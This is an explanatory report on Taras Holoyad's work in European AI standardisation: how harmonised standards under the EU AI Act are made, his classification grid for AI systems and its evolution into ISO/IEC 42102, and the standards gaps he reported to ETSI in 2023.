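# Taras Holoyad and the European standards for the EU AI Act

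## Who is Taras Holoyad, and why does the AI Act need standards?

Taras Holoyad is an electrical engineer who works on standards for artificial intelligence (AI) at the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Federal Network Agency, which regulates electricity, gas, telecommunications, post and railways. The AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets broad requirements for high-risk AI systems and leaves the technical detail to standards, in which committees of experts agree on how to build, test or manage a product. Holoyad took part in German and international committee work on AI and co-wrote a scheme for classifying AI systems. In 2023 he briefed a testing-methods committee at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, on the progress of the European AI standards.

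The OECD's undated profile, *Taras Holoyad*, gives the fullest account of his career. After a master's degree in electrical engineering at the Technical University of Braunschweig, he worked on the calculation of electrical machines in the car industry before moving to standards for information and communications technology. His research interests are machine learning and knowledge representation, which is how to store facts and rules so that a program can reason with them. According to the OECD, he has taken part in discussions of AI requirements at DIN and DKE (the German standards bodies), ETSI, the international bodies ISO and IEC, and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The OECD also lists him as a government member of its Expert Group on AI Compute (the computing power that AI needs).

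The evidence supports calling Holoyad a participant at most. The publisher's flyer for Schmid, Hildesheim and Holoyad's *Künstliche Intelligenz managen und verstehen* (2023), a German handbook on managing and understanding AI, lists Wolfgang Hildesheim as a delegate to the European AI committee. For Holoyad, it lists only his profession and his work on AI standards at the agency in Mainz. ETSI's flyer from about January 2026 names the chairs of its testing committee and its AI group, and neither is Holoyad. On the title slide of Holoyad's *AI Standardisation* (2023), from January of that year, his name is followed by "BMWK", the abbreviation of the federal economics ministry at the time, but the email address beneath it is the agency's. *European standardisation synergy* (2023), his slides from September, shows the agency's name again. Those slides are the latest dated evidence of his post,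 and he may have moved since.

### How a legal requirement becomes a standard

The AI Act needs standards because of the way the EU regulates products. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, that legislation since 1985 has contained only "essential requirements". Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, provide the technical detail. The AI Act applies this method to high-risk AI systems, those in uses or products where they could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is an example.

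For example, Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. A company could pursue this goal in many ways. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, gives several in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*: tools that help a person understand the system's decisions, interfaces that let an operator monitor it and step in, and training. Article 14 doesn't specify which of these the seller of the ranking software should choose, or what evidence would satisfy an inspector that a recruiter can catch and overrule a bad ranking.

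The Commission first issues a standardisation request, a formal order that lists the standards it wants and the deadline. It sent the first one for AI to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act. CENELEC covers electrical technology and CEN most other fields. They accepted the request, numbered M/593, which lists human oversight fifth among its ten topics. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with a version for the final law. CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every six months, including on how they have involved small companies and groups that represent society.

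JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, then writes the text. The two bodies set it up in June 2021 and draw its experts from industry, research and civil society. In January 2023, Holoyad showed a division of labour that assigned human oversight and transparency to working group 4, on foundational and societal aspects.

The JRC acknowledges that drafters may not be able to prescribe the right oversight measures for every AI system in advance. A standard can instead specify how a company must choose measures based on the product's purpose and risks, how it must implement them, and what criteria it must use to test them. To test the ranking software, for example, the company might give recruiters prepared cases, some with faulty rankings, and count how many they correct. The standard also has to set requirements, because a document that contains only advice cannot bring the legal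 benefit that makes harmonised standards attractive.

National standards bodies comment on the draft and vote on it. In Germany, companies can register with DIN to read and comment on drafts, as the Bundesnetzagentur explains in *AI standardisation*. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers, without voting or taking part in the drafting. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation. The officials explain the law to the experts and try to spot early any defect that would later lead to a rejection. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the existing drafts.

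Once CEN and CENELEC have finished a standard, the Commission assesses whether it offers the protection the law demands and whether it fulfils the request. Since a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, in the case *James Elliott Construction*, the Commission has accepted that it is responsible for this final check. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. According to the Commission's guide *Verständnis der Standardisierung des KI-Gesetzes* ("Understanding the standardisation of the AI Act"), an annex to each cited standard maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses. A company could use the annex to find the clauses on oversight that correspond to Article 14. The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw it.

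Once a standard is cited, the law presumes that a product which follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubted the oversight of the ranking software would have to show that it was inadequate. A company that followed an oversight standard would get no such presumption for data quality.

Following the standards is voluntary. Manufacturers "can use other methods", according to a slide presentation by Sebastian Hallensleben (2024), the chair of JTC 21. The seller of the ranking software could design its own oversight measures and argue directly from Article 14, but it would have neither the presumption of conformity nor an agreed benchmark. Although nobody has to use harmonised standards, *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on standards for the robustness of AI, calls them "fundamental for the practical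 implementation" of the Act.

### JTC 21, SC 42 and the German mirror committee

JTC 21 has an international counterpart in SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC. According to DIN (2023), ISO and IEC aim for international agreements that ease world trade, while JTC 21's parent organisations, CEN and CENELEC, aim for common standards and equal conditions of competition within the EU's single market. The European bodies encourage the adoption of international standards as European ones, and write their own where no international standard exists or where particular interests justify it. A standard from SC 42 can therefore become a European standard, but it brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act until the European bodies have adopted it and the Commission has cited it.

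Germany follows both committees through one national committee, NA 043-01-42 GA, which DIN and DKE run jointly. It is a "mirror committee", a national group that tracks a larger committee's work and prepares the country's contributions to it. It dates from January 2018, before JTC 21 existed. DIN's page *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence* names it as the German mirror of SC 42. It is also the German committee responsible for DIN's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a JTC 21 project that began in October 2025. Holoyad put forward his classification scheme through this committee, heading the slides of his *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems* as a contribution from NA 043-01-42 GA to JTC 21.

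An expert in Holoyad's position can influence a standard but cannot decide it. He can propose a new project, comment on a draft and try to persuade the German committee to adopt a position. If his national body puts him forward, he can also join JTC 21's working groups and help write the text. Those groups work by consensus, so no expert can get a proposal adopted alone, and the national bodies cast the formal vote. An expert also cannot change Article 14, because that requires new legislation, or give a standard legal effect, because that requires a citation by the Commission.

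Outsiders have trouble seeing who did what inside these groups. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society organisation, asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and for the agendas and minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that the department concerned did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents that gave the affiliations. The organisation's complaint about this secrecy led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. A reader interested in one expert therefore has to rely mostly on that expert's own publications and slides.

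### The ten requested topics

The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and Holoyad gave ETSI the same list in September 2023:

1. Risk management: finding and reducing the risks an AI system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights.
2. Data governance and quality: the handling and the condition of the datasets behind an AI system.
3. Record keeping: automatic logs of what the system does.
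4. Transparency: the information that users of the system receive.
5. Human oversight: people's ability to monitor, control and override the system.
6. Accuracy: how to choose, measure and report suitable measures of correctness.
7. Robustness: resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings.
8. Cybersecurity: protection suited to the risks of AI systems.
9. Quality management: the provider's internal procedures, including monitoring after the product is on the market.
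10. Conformity assessment: the procedures for checking that a system meets the requirements.

The request does not cover the Act's separate obligations for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models. But the JRC expects the standards to apply to high-risk systems that have such a model as a component.

### The Bundesnetzagentur's position and powers

Holoyad's employer, the Bundesnetzagentur, has published a position on AI standards, which is not necessarily his own. The agency argues that standards give industry clarity and users a reason for trust, and that companies develop and sell products faster when they know exactly which requirements apply. It wants the work to move at a "swift pace". It offers to support the process and to talk with German participants to balance their interests and develop proposals for a common understanding. It also says it has been involved in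 the national, European and international bodies from the beginning. In this position, the agency discusses standardisation in general and takes no side on any particular draft.

In *ETSI publishes technical report on testing AI and ML systems*, Fraunhofer FOKUS credits the agency, the University of Göttingen and FOKUS itself with developing TR 103 910, ETSI's report on how to test machine-learning systems. The report came out of ETSI MTS, the testing committee to which Holoyad gave his slides. FOKUS names no individuals, so it is unknown whether he contributed.

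Since 29 July 2026 the agency has also been responsible for enforcing the AI Act. Telecompaper reported in *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* that a German law on market surveillance and the promotion of innovation in AI makes the agency monitor whether AI systems comply and act as the central office for complaints about violations. General-purpose models remain with the European AI Office, part of the Commission. The agency runs an online "compliance compass" for companies unsure whether the Act affects them, but stresses in its web guide *AI Act* that its guidance is not binding. The Bundesnetzagentur also takes part in the bodies that write the standards. Once the Commission has cited a standard, the presumption of conformity will require the agency to treat a system that follows it as lawful unless the agency can show otherwise.

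### Holoyad's documents

At least seven public documents bear Holoyad's name as author or co-author:

- December 2020: Hildesheim, Holoyad and colleagues, *Managing and Understanding Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, a 64-page booklet on the classification scheme.
- August 2021: Schmid, Hildesheim and colleagues, *The AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid*, a peer-reviewed paper by the same four people, online that month and in a journal issue in November.
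- 2022: *Proposal for a Common Classification of AI Systems*, slides on the same scheme, with only ETSI's document number to date them.
- January 2023: *AI Standardisation*, slides for ETSI MTS that survey the bodies at work on AI.
- February 2023: Hildesheim, Holoyad and Schmid, *Künstliche Intelligenz managen und verstehen*, the 312-page handbook, which the three also edited.
- June 2023: Holoyad, *SR on AI*, slides for ETSI MTS on the state of the Act and of the standardisation request.
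- September 2023: *European standardisation synergy*, slides for ETSI MTS on the standards available or planned for each of the ten topics.

The booklet, the paper and the handbook are the best evidence of the ideas Holoyad was willing to publish under his name, though he had co-authors on all three. The 2022 slides argue for a proposal, but on behalf of the German committee.

The slides from 2023 are briefings, so they are better evidence of what Holoyad reported than of what he believed. In January he closed with possible ETSI projects on testing and trustworthiness, the closest he comes to a suggestion of his own in these three sets. In June he credited every substantive slide to someone else, mostly to a talk that Tatjana Evas had given at JTC 21's plenary meeting on 22 May, and in September he did the same, mainly citing JTC 21's work programme. One June slide refers to "our suggested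 changes", but it credits Evas, so the "our" may well be hers.

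## What classification of AI systems did he propose, and what became of it?

In 2021 Holoyad and three co-authors published the AI Methods, Capabilities and Criticality Grid, which describes AI systems by the techniques they use, the abilities those techniques give them and the damage they could do. In 2022 Holoyad proposed a version of it to JTC 21 on behalf of the German committee. In 2023 SC 42 began an international standard on the same subject, ISO/IEC 42102, which he later edited. By mid-2026 that standard was a public draft, and its headings no longer included criticality.

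### The three axes of the grid

Schmid and colleagues wrote their paper when the EU had just proposed to base the assessment of high-risk systems on European standards. They argued that such standards need a robust way to classify the products they assess. They also had buyers and investors in mind, since a common scheme would make it easier to compare products and find components worth reusing. They took the split between methods and capabilities from a position paper by the EU's expert group on AI.

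The methods axis covers the algorithms inside a system, in four families:

- Problem solving, optimisation, planning and decision-making: the program searches for a series of steps towards a goal, or for the best available solution.
- Knowledge representation and reasoning: people encode facts and rules, and the program draws conclusions from them.
- Machine learning: the program derives general rules from individual cases.
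- Hybrid learning: the program combines approaches, for example by using an evolutionary algorithm to adjust a neural network.

A more common division separates symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules, from sub-symbolic AI, such as neural networks. The authors found this too coarse because many planning and decision methods mix the two. They admitted that some methods also fit several of their own families, and classified those by following Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook or the category for which each method was first proposed. They called the result a snapshot and planned an online version that others could help refine.

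The capabilities axis describes what a system can do with its algorithms: sense, process and understand, act, and communicate. It draws on psychology and education, where researchers have classified human abilities since the 1950s. The "process and understand" category uses the revised version of Benjamin Bloom's taxonomy of learning goals, which crosses four kinds of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural and metacognitive, which includes knowledge about one's own thinking) with six levels of difficulty, giving up to 24 abilities. The taxonomy provides a ready-made vocabulary, but educators designed it for students, so a tester would still have to work out how to measure "conceptual knowledge" in a program.

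The third axis, criticality, is included because the same technology can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. Its five levels come from the German Data Ethics Commission, which advised the federal government.

| Level | Possible damage | Example | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Purchase recommendations | Check for correctness, no special regulation |
| 2 | Some | Non-personalised dynamic pricing | Disclosure duties and audits |
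| 3 | Regular or significant | Automated credit allocation | In addition, approval procedures and outside controls |
| 4 | Substantial | Medical diagnosis | In addition, published algorithms and a way to intervene directly |
| 5 | Unacceptable | Autonomous weapons | Partial or complete ban |

The paper's first test case, software that recognises traffic signs, shows why the third axis, criticality, is useful. The method is a convolutional neural network, a type of network specialised for images, and the capability is sensing. Both are the same in a garbage truck, where the software only assists the driver, and in a self-driving car. The criticality is higher in the car, at level 4, so the paper concludes that regulators should treat the two vehicles differently.

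The second case, automated settlement of insurance claims, works less well. The paper splits the process into steps and rates each one, which is sensible for a system with many components. For a dented fender, it puts case evaluation and payment at level 3, although elsewhere it gives automatic claims settlement as an example of level 2. It also suggests that damage in a nuclear power plant could reach level 5. But level 5 calls for a ban, and it is hard to see why insurers should be banned from automating a claim because the insured loss is large. The paper seems to confuse the damage behind the claim with the damage the software could cause. If the scheme's inventors had trouble applying the levels consistently, two inspectors would probably disagree too.

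### The German contribution to JTC 21

By 2022 criticality had become less central. Holoyad's slides for JTC 21 were titled as a classification "based on Methods and Capabilities", and they presented risk only as an example of how the scheme could be used. The risk classes would come from outside the scheme, and he excluded systems built to harm people. The change was arguably an improvement, because engineers can usually agree on whether a product contains a neural network, whereas how much harm is acceptable is a political question.

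He named four places in the draft AI Act where the classification would help:

- Annex I, the list of techniques that determined which software counted as AI.
- Article 11, on the technical documentation that a provider must draw up.
- Article 13, on transparency towards the users of a system.
- Article 60, on an EU database of high-risk systems.

He also suggested using the classification in product labels, conformity assessment and market surveillance. The slides list these uses as bullet points, with no worked example of a technical file or database entry.

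The grid fit most naturally with Annex I of the Commission's 2021 draft, which listed three groups of techniques: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical approaches together with search and optimisation. The grid's first three families cover much the same techniques in more detail. A standard that explained the families could have helped companies work out whether the law applied to them.

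That use soon disappeared. In June 2023 Holoyad passed on to ETSI a comparison, credited to Tatjana Evas, of the definitions of "AI system" then under negotiation. The Commission had defined AI as software developed with the techniques in Annex I. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both wanted to drop the annex. The Council's definition still named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, but the Parliament's named no technique.

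The final Act's definition doesn't name any techniques either. It covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act still has an Annex I, but it now lists EU product laws.

### An illustration: two versions of a CV-ranking tool

Suppose a company builds two versions of a CV-ranking tool. It trains the first on past applications and the resulting hiring decisions. Its staff write the rules for the second by hand, awarding five points for a relevant degree and two for each year of experience.

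The two versions differ on the grid only in their method. The first falls under machine learning, specifically supervised learning, because each past application comes with a known outcome. The second falls under knowledge representation and reasoning. Both have the capability to process and understand, because they evaluate applications. Their criticality is also the same, because a wrongly rejected applicant loses the job either way. Level 3 seems about right, since the paper puts automated credit allocation there.

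Knowing which method a tool uses helps a tester decide how to check it. With the trained version, the tester would look for bias in the past hiring decisions and try the tool on applications it hasn't seen. With the hand-written version, the tester could start by reading the rules.

It is much less useful for deciding whether the tool is high-risk. Annex III of the Act covers AI systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, whatever technique they use. The Act exempts some systems in the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people, as a CV-ranking tool does. Both versions of the tool are therefore high-risk if they are AI systems.

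But the hand-written version may not be an AI system under the Act. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that automatically execute rules defined only by people, but includes systems that infer from encoded knowledge. A simple points table would probably fall outside the Act, while an expert system that combines hundreds of rules to reach new conclusions would probably fall inside. Both would belong to the same family on the grid, so the company could classify its tool correctly and still not know whether the Act applied.

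The grid's risk level wouldn't determine the company's duties under the Act either. The proposal called for third-party controls at level 3, but the Act generally lets the provider of a recruitment system assess its own compliance.

### Which uses survive in the final Act

The other three uses survive, though in a weaker form than the slides suggest.

Technical documentation is the strongest of them. The Act requires providers to describe a high-risk system's general logic, algorithms and main design choices. The methods axis could give providers consistent terms for part of this description, but it would not cover most of the documentation, including the description of the training data and the test results.

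Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that cover a system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". The word "capabilities" also appears in the grid, but has a more abstract meaning there. A recruiter learns little from reading that a tool can "process and understand", because they need to know how accurate its ranking is and for which applicants it works badly.

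The Act also keeps the database, now under Article 71. Providers must enter their system's intended purpose and a short description of its operating logic. Labels from the grid would make the entries easier to search and compare, for example if an authority wanted to find every recruitment system that uses machine learning. But the Act doesn't require such labels, so adding them would be voluntary.

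The five criticality levels have no direct counterpart in the AI Act. In *AI-Act Einstieg in die nationale Umsetzung für KMUs*, a Bundesnetzagentur presentation for small companies, Aurin (2025) counts four risk levels in the Act.

The OECD designed a rival scheme, the Framework for the Classification of AI Systems, for policymakers. It covers where and how people use a system as well as what the system can do. The OECD gives the example of facial recognition, which works well for securing a smartphone but can infringe human rights in other contexts. The framework has five dimensions: people and planet, economic context, data and input, AI model, and task and output. The grid's methods and capabilities correspond roughly to the last two.

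The intended uses overlap, since the OECD framework is also meant for registries and risk assessment. The OECD's questions about context are closer to the Act's own test for whether a system is high-risk. The grid is better suited to a laboratory choosing a testing method. The grid also has no separate place for data, which is the biggest difference between the two CV-ranking tools after their algorithms.

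### How the scheme reached ISO/IEC 42102

Schmid and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the grid was "at the heart" of Germany's roadmap for AI standards. That overstates the grid's place, at least in the second edition. DIN's flyer for that edition mentions AI methods and capabilities as one foundational topic alongside terminology, language technologies, quantum AI and others. The topic was still on the German agenda in December 2024, when *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI*, DIN's progress report on the roadmap, included ISO/IEC 42102 among the projects carrying it out.

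The international project began on 23 August 2023, according to DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2026). Its original English title was "Taxonomy of AI system methods and capabilities". Methods and capabilities are also the two axes in Holoyad's slides.

Holoyad was the project editor of ISO/IEC 42102. In ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024), the committee re-appoints "Taras Hoyland (Germany)" to that role. The surname is almost certainly a misspelling, since the first name, country and subject all match. A project editor maintains the draft and works the experts' comments into it, while the working group decides what it should contain. This is a more formal role than any on record for him in JTC 21. The word "re-appoints" implies that he already had the job before October 2024. The public pages for the 2026 draft don't name an editor, so it is unclear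 whether he still has it.

At the same meeting, SC 42 supported a nine-month extension, which moved the planned publication date to 30 April 2027. The United Kingdom objected. The resolutions don't include reasons for the extension or the objection. The committee also registered a preliminary project on methods specific to natural language processing, partly to explore whether to extend ISO/IEC 42102 to cover them. Some people working on language systems apparently wanted more detail than the general categories provided.

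The current draft's table of contents (DIN, 2026) still groups the methods into four families, now called conventional AI, symbolic AI, machine learning and hybrid AI. The subheadings under hybrid AI (hybrid neural systems, learning with knowledge, and conversational learning) match topics in the 2021 paper, as do the four kinds of knowledge borrowed from Bloom. These matches and Holoyad's editorship make it very likely that the standard grew out of the grid, although SC 42's resolutions don't mention the paper.

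The draft differs from the grid in two important ways. Criticality does not appear in any heading, so the risk axis, already optional in the 2022 slides, seems to be gone. The draft also adds a fifth group of capabilities, emergent behaviour, which includes creativity, multimodality (handling several kinds of data, such as text and images) and generative AI.

The new group brings the scheme closer to current AI systems, but it also makes the axes harder to tell apart, because optimisation, decision-making and planning now appear both as methods and as emergent capabilities. A user will have to decide whether "planning" refers to the algorithm or to what the system can do with it. The draft offers some help with this, including a guide to describing a system and a worked example of a humanoid football robot.

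By 14 November 2025, when the comment period on the committee draft closed, ISO/IEC had also changed the English title to "Framework for characterizing AI system methods and capabilities". The German title still says "Taxonomie". The scope is now "a framework of descriptors" rather than guidance on classification. ISO/IEC has not publicly explained the change, but the new wording suits the material better, because a taxonomy suggests one correct place for each system, while a system can have any number of descriptors. Schmid and colleagues had conceded in 2021 that many methods don't fit neatly into one category.

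### The case for a European version

JTC 21's project to adopt ISO/IEC 42102 began on 28 October 2024, according to DIN's *Information technology*. It runs under the Vienna Agreement, which lets ISO and CEN develop a standard together. BSI, the British standards body, published the argument for the proposal on a page inviting comments, *NWIP Taxonomy AI system methods and capabilities*. The page lists no author, and Holoyad's editorship alone doesn't show that he wrote the text.

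According to the proposal, the standard could meet some of the transparency requirements in the standardisation request, such as information on a system's operation, capabilities and limitations. The proposal also lists many uses for the standard, including documentation, databases, labelling and choosing test procedures. Several of these uses were in Holoyad's 2022 slides, but others are new, such as organising logs, specifying what a client expects from a contractor and keeping an overview of AI systems recalled from the European market. The list still includes criticality, which users could show alongside a system's technical composition.

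The proposal's boldest claim is that there is "basically no standard for specifying the capabilities of AI systems", and that ISO/IEC 42102 would close "a very wide gap". In support, it quotes four passages from the AI Act that mention capabilities. All four come from the recitals, which explain the law but create no obligations of their own, and two concern general-purpose AI models, which the standardisation request doesn't cover. Article 13, which is binding and applies to high-risk systems, would have been better evidence.

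The gap is also narrower than the proposal suggests. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 12792, 2025) has clauses on capabilities and functional limitations, and it is already a European standard. SC 42 was well into that project when JTC 21 took up ISO/IEC 42102. It would be fairer to say that ISO/IEC 12792 calls for providers to disclose capabilities, while ISO/IEC 42102 offers a detailed vocabulary for describing them, which would be a useful but modest addition.

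A European edition that only "provides guidance", in the proposal's words, would not create a presumption of conformity. The standard is more likely to matter if other standards refer to its terms, for instance to specify different tests for different methods.

ISO/IEC 22989, the basic terminology standard for AI, has completed the full route from international to German standard. ISO and IEC published it in 2022, it became a European standard in 2023, and DIN (2024) issued the German edition in September 2024. It defines the concepts that a classification has to use, and the same SC 42 working group on foundational standards is responsible for both documents.

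Its terms are still changing. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) set October 2026 as the target for a first amendment and supported making it available free of charge. DIN's *Information technology* shows that a project to adopt a second amendment in Europe began in December 2025. The descriptors in ISO/IEC 42102 will have to stay consistent with these changes.

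ISO/IEC 42102 has not completed that route. ISO/IEC registered it as a Draft International Standard on 13 April 2026. DIN (2026) collected German comments from 12 June to 12 August, and the international enquiry ran until 7 September (ISO/IEC, 2026). The draft needs approval from at least 75% of voting member bodies, and if it passes, a vote on a final draft follows (ISO, 2026). The public project pages record the start of the 12-week ballot but not its result. The target publication date is 30 April 2027, more than five years after the grid first appeared.

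## Which standards did he report as missing in 2023?

In September 2023 Holoyad showed ETSI's testing committee where the planned AI Act standards had gaps. The largest were in accuracy and robustness, and others concerned bias in data, transparency and conformity assessment. Work to fill most of these gaps has since started. By late 2026, however, the Commission had cited a finished standard for only one gap, the one in quality management.

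Holoyad gave each of the ten requested topics a slide listing existing standards, drafts and gaps. The lists are the committee's inventory, which he took from JTC 21's work programme. They contain 18 gap entries, ten of them on accuracy and robustness. The entry "data quality and bias treatment" appears twice.

Logging, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management had no marked gap, but their standards were not necessarily ready. The only entry for human oversight was a European draft.

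### Risk management

The risk slide lists the international guidance document ISO/IEC 23894 and a preliminary European project for an "AI risk catalogue and risk management". Oddly, it marks a quality management system suited to the Act as missing, which is a separate topic from risk management. EN 18286 now fills that gap, and the Commission announced its citation in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

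The international guidance was a poor fit for the Act, which protects individuals. The JRC found that existing international work tends instead to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI. Suppose the CV-ranking tool wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants a year. The company expects one of them to sue, which would cost it €20,000, while repairing the tool would cost €100,000. If the company considers only its own finances, it will not repair the tool. A standard for the Act has to account for the harm to all 200 applicants and set requirements that an inspector can check.

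JTC 21's draft standard, prEN 18228, takes this approach ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), it is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". It defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and covers health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must:

- set criteria for acceptable risk
- identify hazards in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse
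- estimate the risks, reduce them and test the result
- judge the remaining risk and keep collecting information after the sale.

The draft doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. The company selling the ranking tool would need objective criteria, but it would decide for itself how many wrongful rejections to tolerate. One standard for every sector probably couldn't set a number, but without one, two competitors could set very different limits. The annex on fundamental rights, where companies will probably need the most help, is informative, so it adds no requirements.

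The risk catalogue seems to remain only as an annex of example hazards. The Bundesnetzagentur slides of January 2023 already listed a separate checklist of AI risks among the projects. That checklist was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg.

### Data and bias

For data, the September slides list ISO/IEC 8183, on the data life cycle, and three parts of the ISO/IEC 5259 series, on quality measures, quality management and the process for achieving quality. They identify "data quality and bias treatment" in the context of the Act as missing.

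Data can be complete and free of errors and still be biased. If a company's managers favoured men, for example, a tool trained on its hiring records will probably do the same. Article 10 of the Act requires providers to look for such bias and mitigate it. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the European standards bodies, explains that Article 10 leaves much of the technical detail to standards. The JRC expects the standards to tie data measures to the risks the provider has identified, and to specify what evidence shows that the measures work.

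JTC 21 began work on two standards in November 2024. One, prEN 18284, will define metrics and methods for assessing whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*. The other, prEN 18283, covers bias in data and bias from the algorithm's design.

Davenport, who leads the working group responsible for the bias standard, outlines it in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*. The outline has separate chapters on reducing bias and on reducing its impact. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" beside the section on measures of bias, which suggests the experts had not settled how to measure it.

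DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes prEN 18283 as covering bias that is "unwanted" according to the provider's and deployer's own specifications, which limits the standard's scope. If a company deliberately programmed its tool to prefer applicants without career breaks, the resulting disadvantage for mothers might fall outside the standard, and the company would then have to catch it through risk management.

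### One document for four topics

One planned European standard, "AI trustworthiness characterisation", appeared under logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. Treating these together makes some sense, because a recruiter can only overrule a ranking sensibly if they understand it, and a log is needed to show afterwards whether they did. But a delay to this one document would hold up all four topics.

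JTC 21 eventually split it up. In February 2026, the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, described a Part 1 on logging, transparency and human oversight and a Part 2 on accuracy and robustness. By July, logging, transparency and oversight were Parts 1, 2 and 3, and cybersecurity had its own standard. The public records lag behind these changes. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) still gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency.

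A logging standard must specify which events a system records and how long the company keeps them. The JRC suggests a minimum set, including timestamps, software versions and user actions, plus a method for choosing what else to log. The draft of Part 1, in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), requires automatic recording throughout the system's life cycle. If a possible harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. This matters for a rejected applicant, who may learn only months later that software filtered them out.

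On transparency, the slides proposed complementing ISO/IEC 12792, the international list of what providers could disclose. The JRC wanted additional requirements to ensure that the information is complete and understandable to its readers. Part 2 is now meant to set them. If Part 3 follows the JRC's advice, it will set requirements for choosing and testing oversight measures. SC 42's own oversight project, ISO/IEC 42105, offers only guidance.

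### Accuracy and robustness

The accuracy slide lists one envisaged standard, for systems that process language. Its five gaps are:

- computer vision
- classification
- regression (predicting a number), recommendation and clustering (grouping similar items)
- guidelines for improving accuracy
- guidelines and requirements for accuracy thresholds.

A standard has to help companies choose a suitable measure before they set a minimum score, because a useless tool can score well on the wrong measure. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 job applicants are qualified and a tool rejects everyone. Its accuracy is 90%, because it is right about the 900 unqualified applicants, but it finds none of the qualified ones.

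The JRC doubts that a standard can prescribe measures and thresholds for every system. It wants general requirements that make providers show that their choices are appropriate. The standards will therefore probably fill the threshold gap with a procedure rather than fixed numbers.

The gaps for particular tasks are closing faster. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on computer vision, prEN 18281, covers numerical metrics and other evaluation methods and sets requirements for applying them. In 2023 the slides suggested adopting ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers classification. SC 42 is now developing a standard with the same number that also covers regression, clustering and recommendation. ETUC reported that by February 2026 the language standard, ISO/IEC 23282, had been approved with comments.

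For robustness, the slides list only a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, which covers statistical methods for neural networks. The gaps they identify are taxonomies for language and vision systems, guidelines for improving robustness and setting thresholds, and assessment methods for systems that don't use neural networks.

The last of these gaps may be easier to close than it looks. The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about neural networks, but some testing methods could carry over to other systems. For example, a tester could misspell a job title in a CV and see how far the applicant's rank moves, whether the ranking tool uses a neural network or decision trees.

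Accuracy and robustness have nevertheless fallen behind the other topics. In February 2026 a draft covering both was due to go to the Commission before a public enquiry, when national bodies collect comments and vote. In August JTC 21 instead opened a separate project for each, which DIN lists as Part 4 (accuracy) and Part 5 (robustness).

### Cybersecurity and conformity assessment

The cybersecurity slide marks no gaps, but the search for them was still under way. Holoyad reported that a joint topic group would define security goals, survey threats and carry out a gap analysis. Its members included JTC 21, JTC 13 (the cybersecurity committee of CEN and CENELEC), ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency) and ETSI's group on securing AI. The slide also lists the general security standard ISO/IEC 27001 and international projects on AI threats and privacy.

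JTC 21's working group on "joint standardization" has since drafted a dedicated standard, prEN 18282. It deals with five problems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026): poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained models, inputs designed to cause errors, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each one. An attacker could poison the ranking tool's training data, for example, by slipping in fake applications. The draft leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use an alternative if it can justify the choice.

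For conformity assessment, Holoyad's slides mark five gaps: data quality and bias again, testing, an assessment framework for the Act, requirements for bodies that certify AI systems, and the competence of auditors and other professionals. The slides also list ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in 2025, but it covers bodies that certify a company's AI management system, not its AI products.

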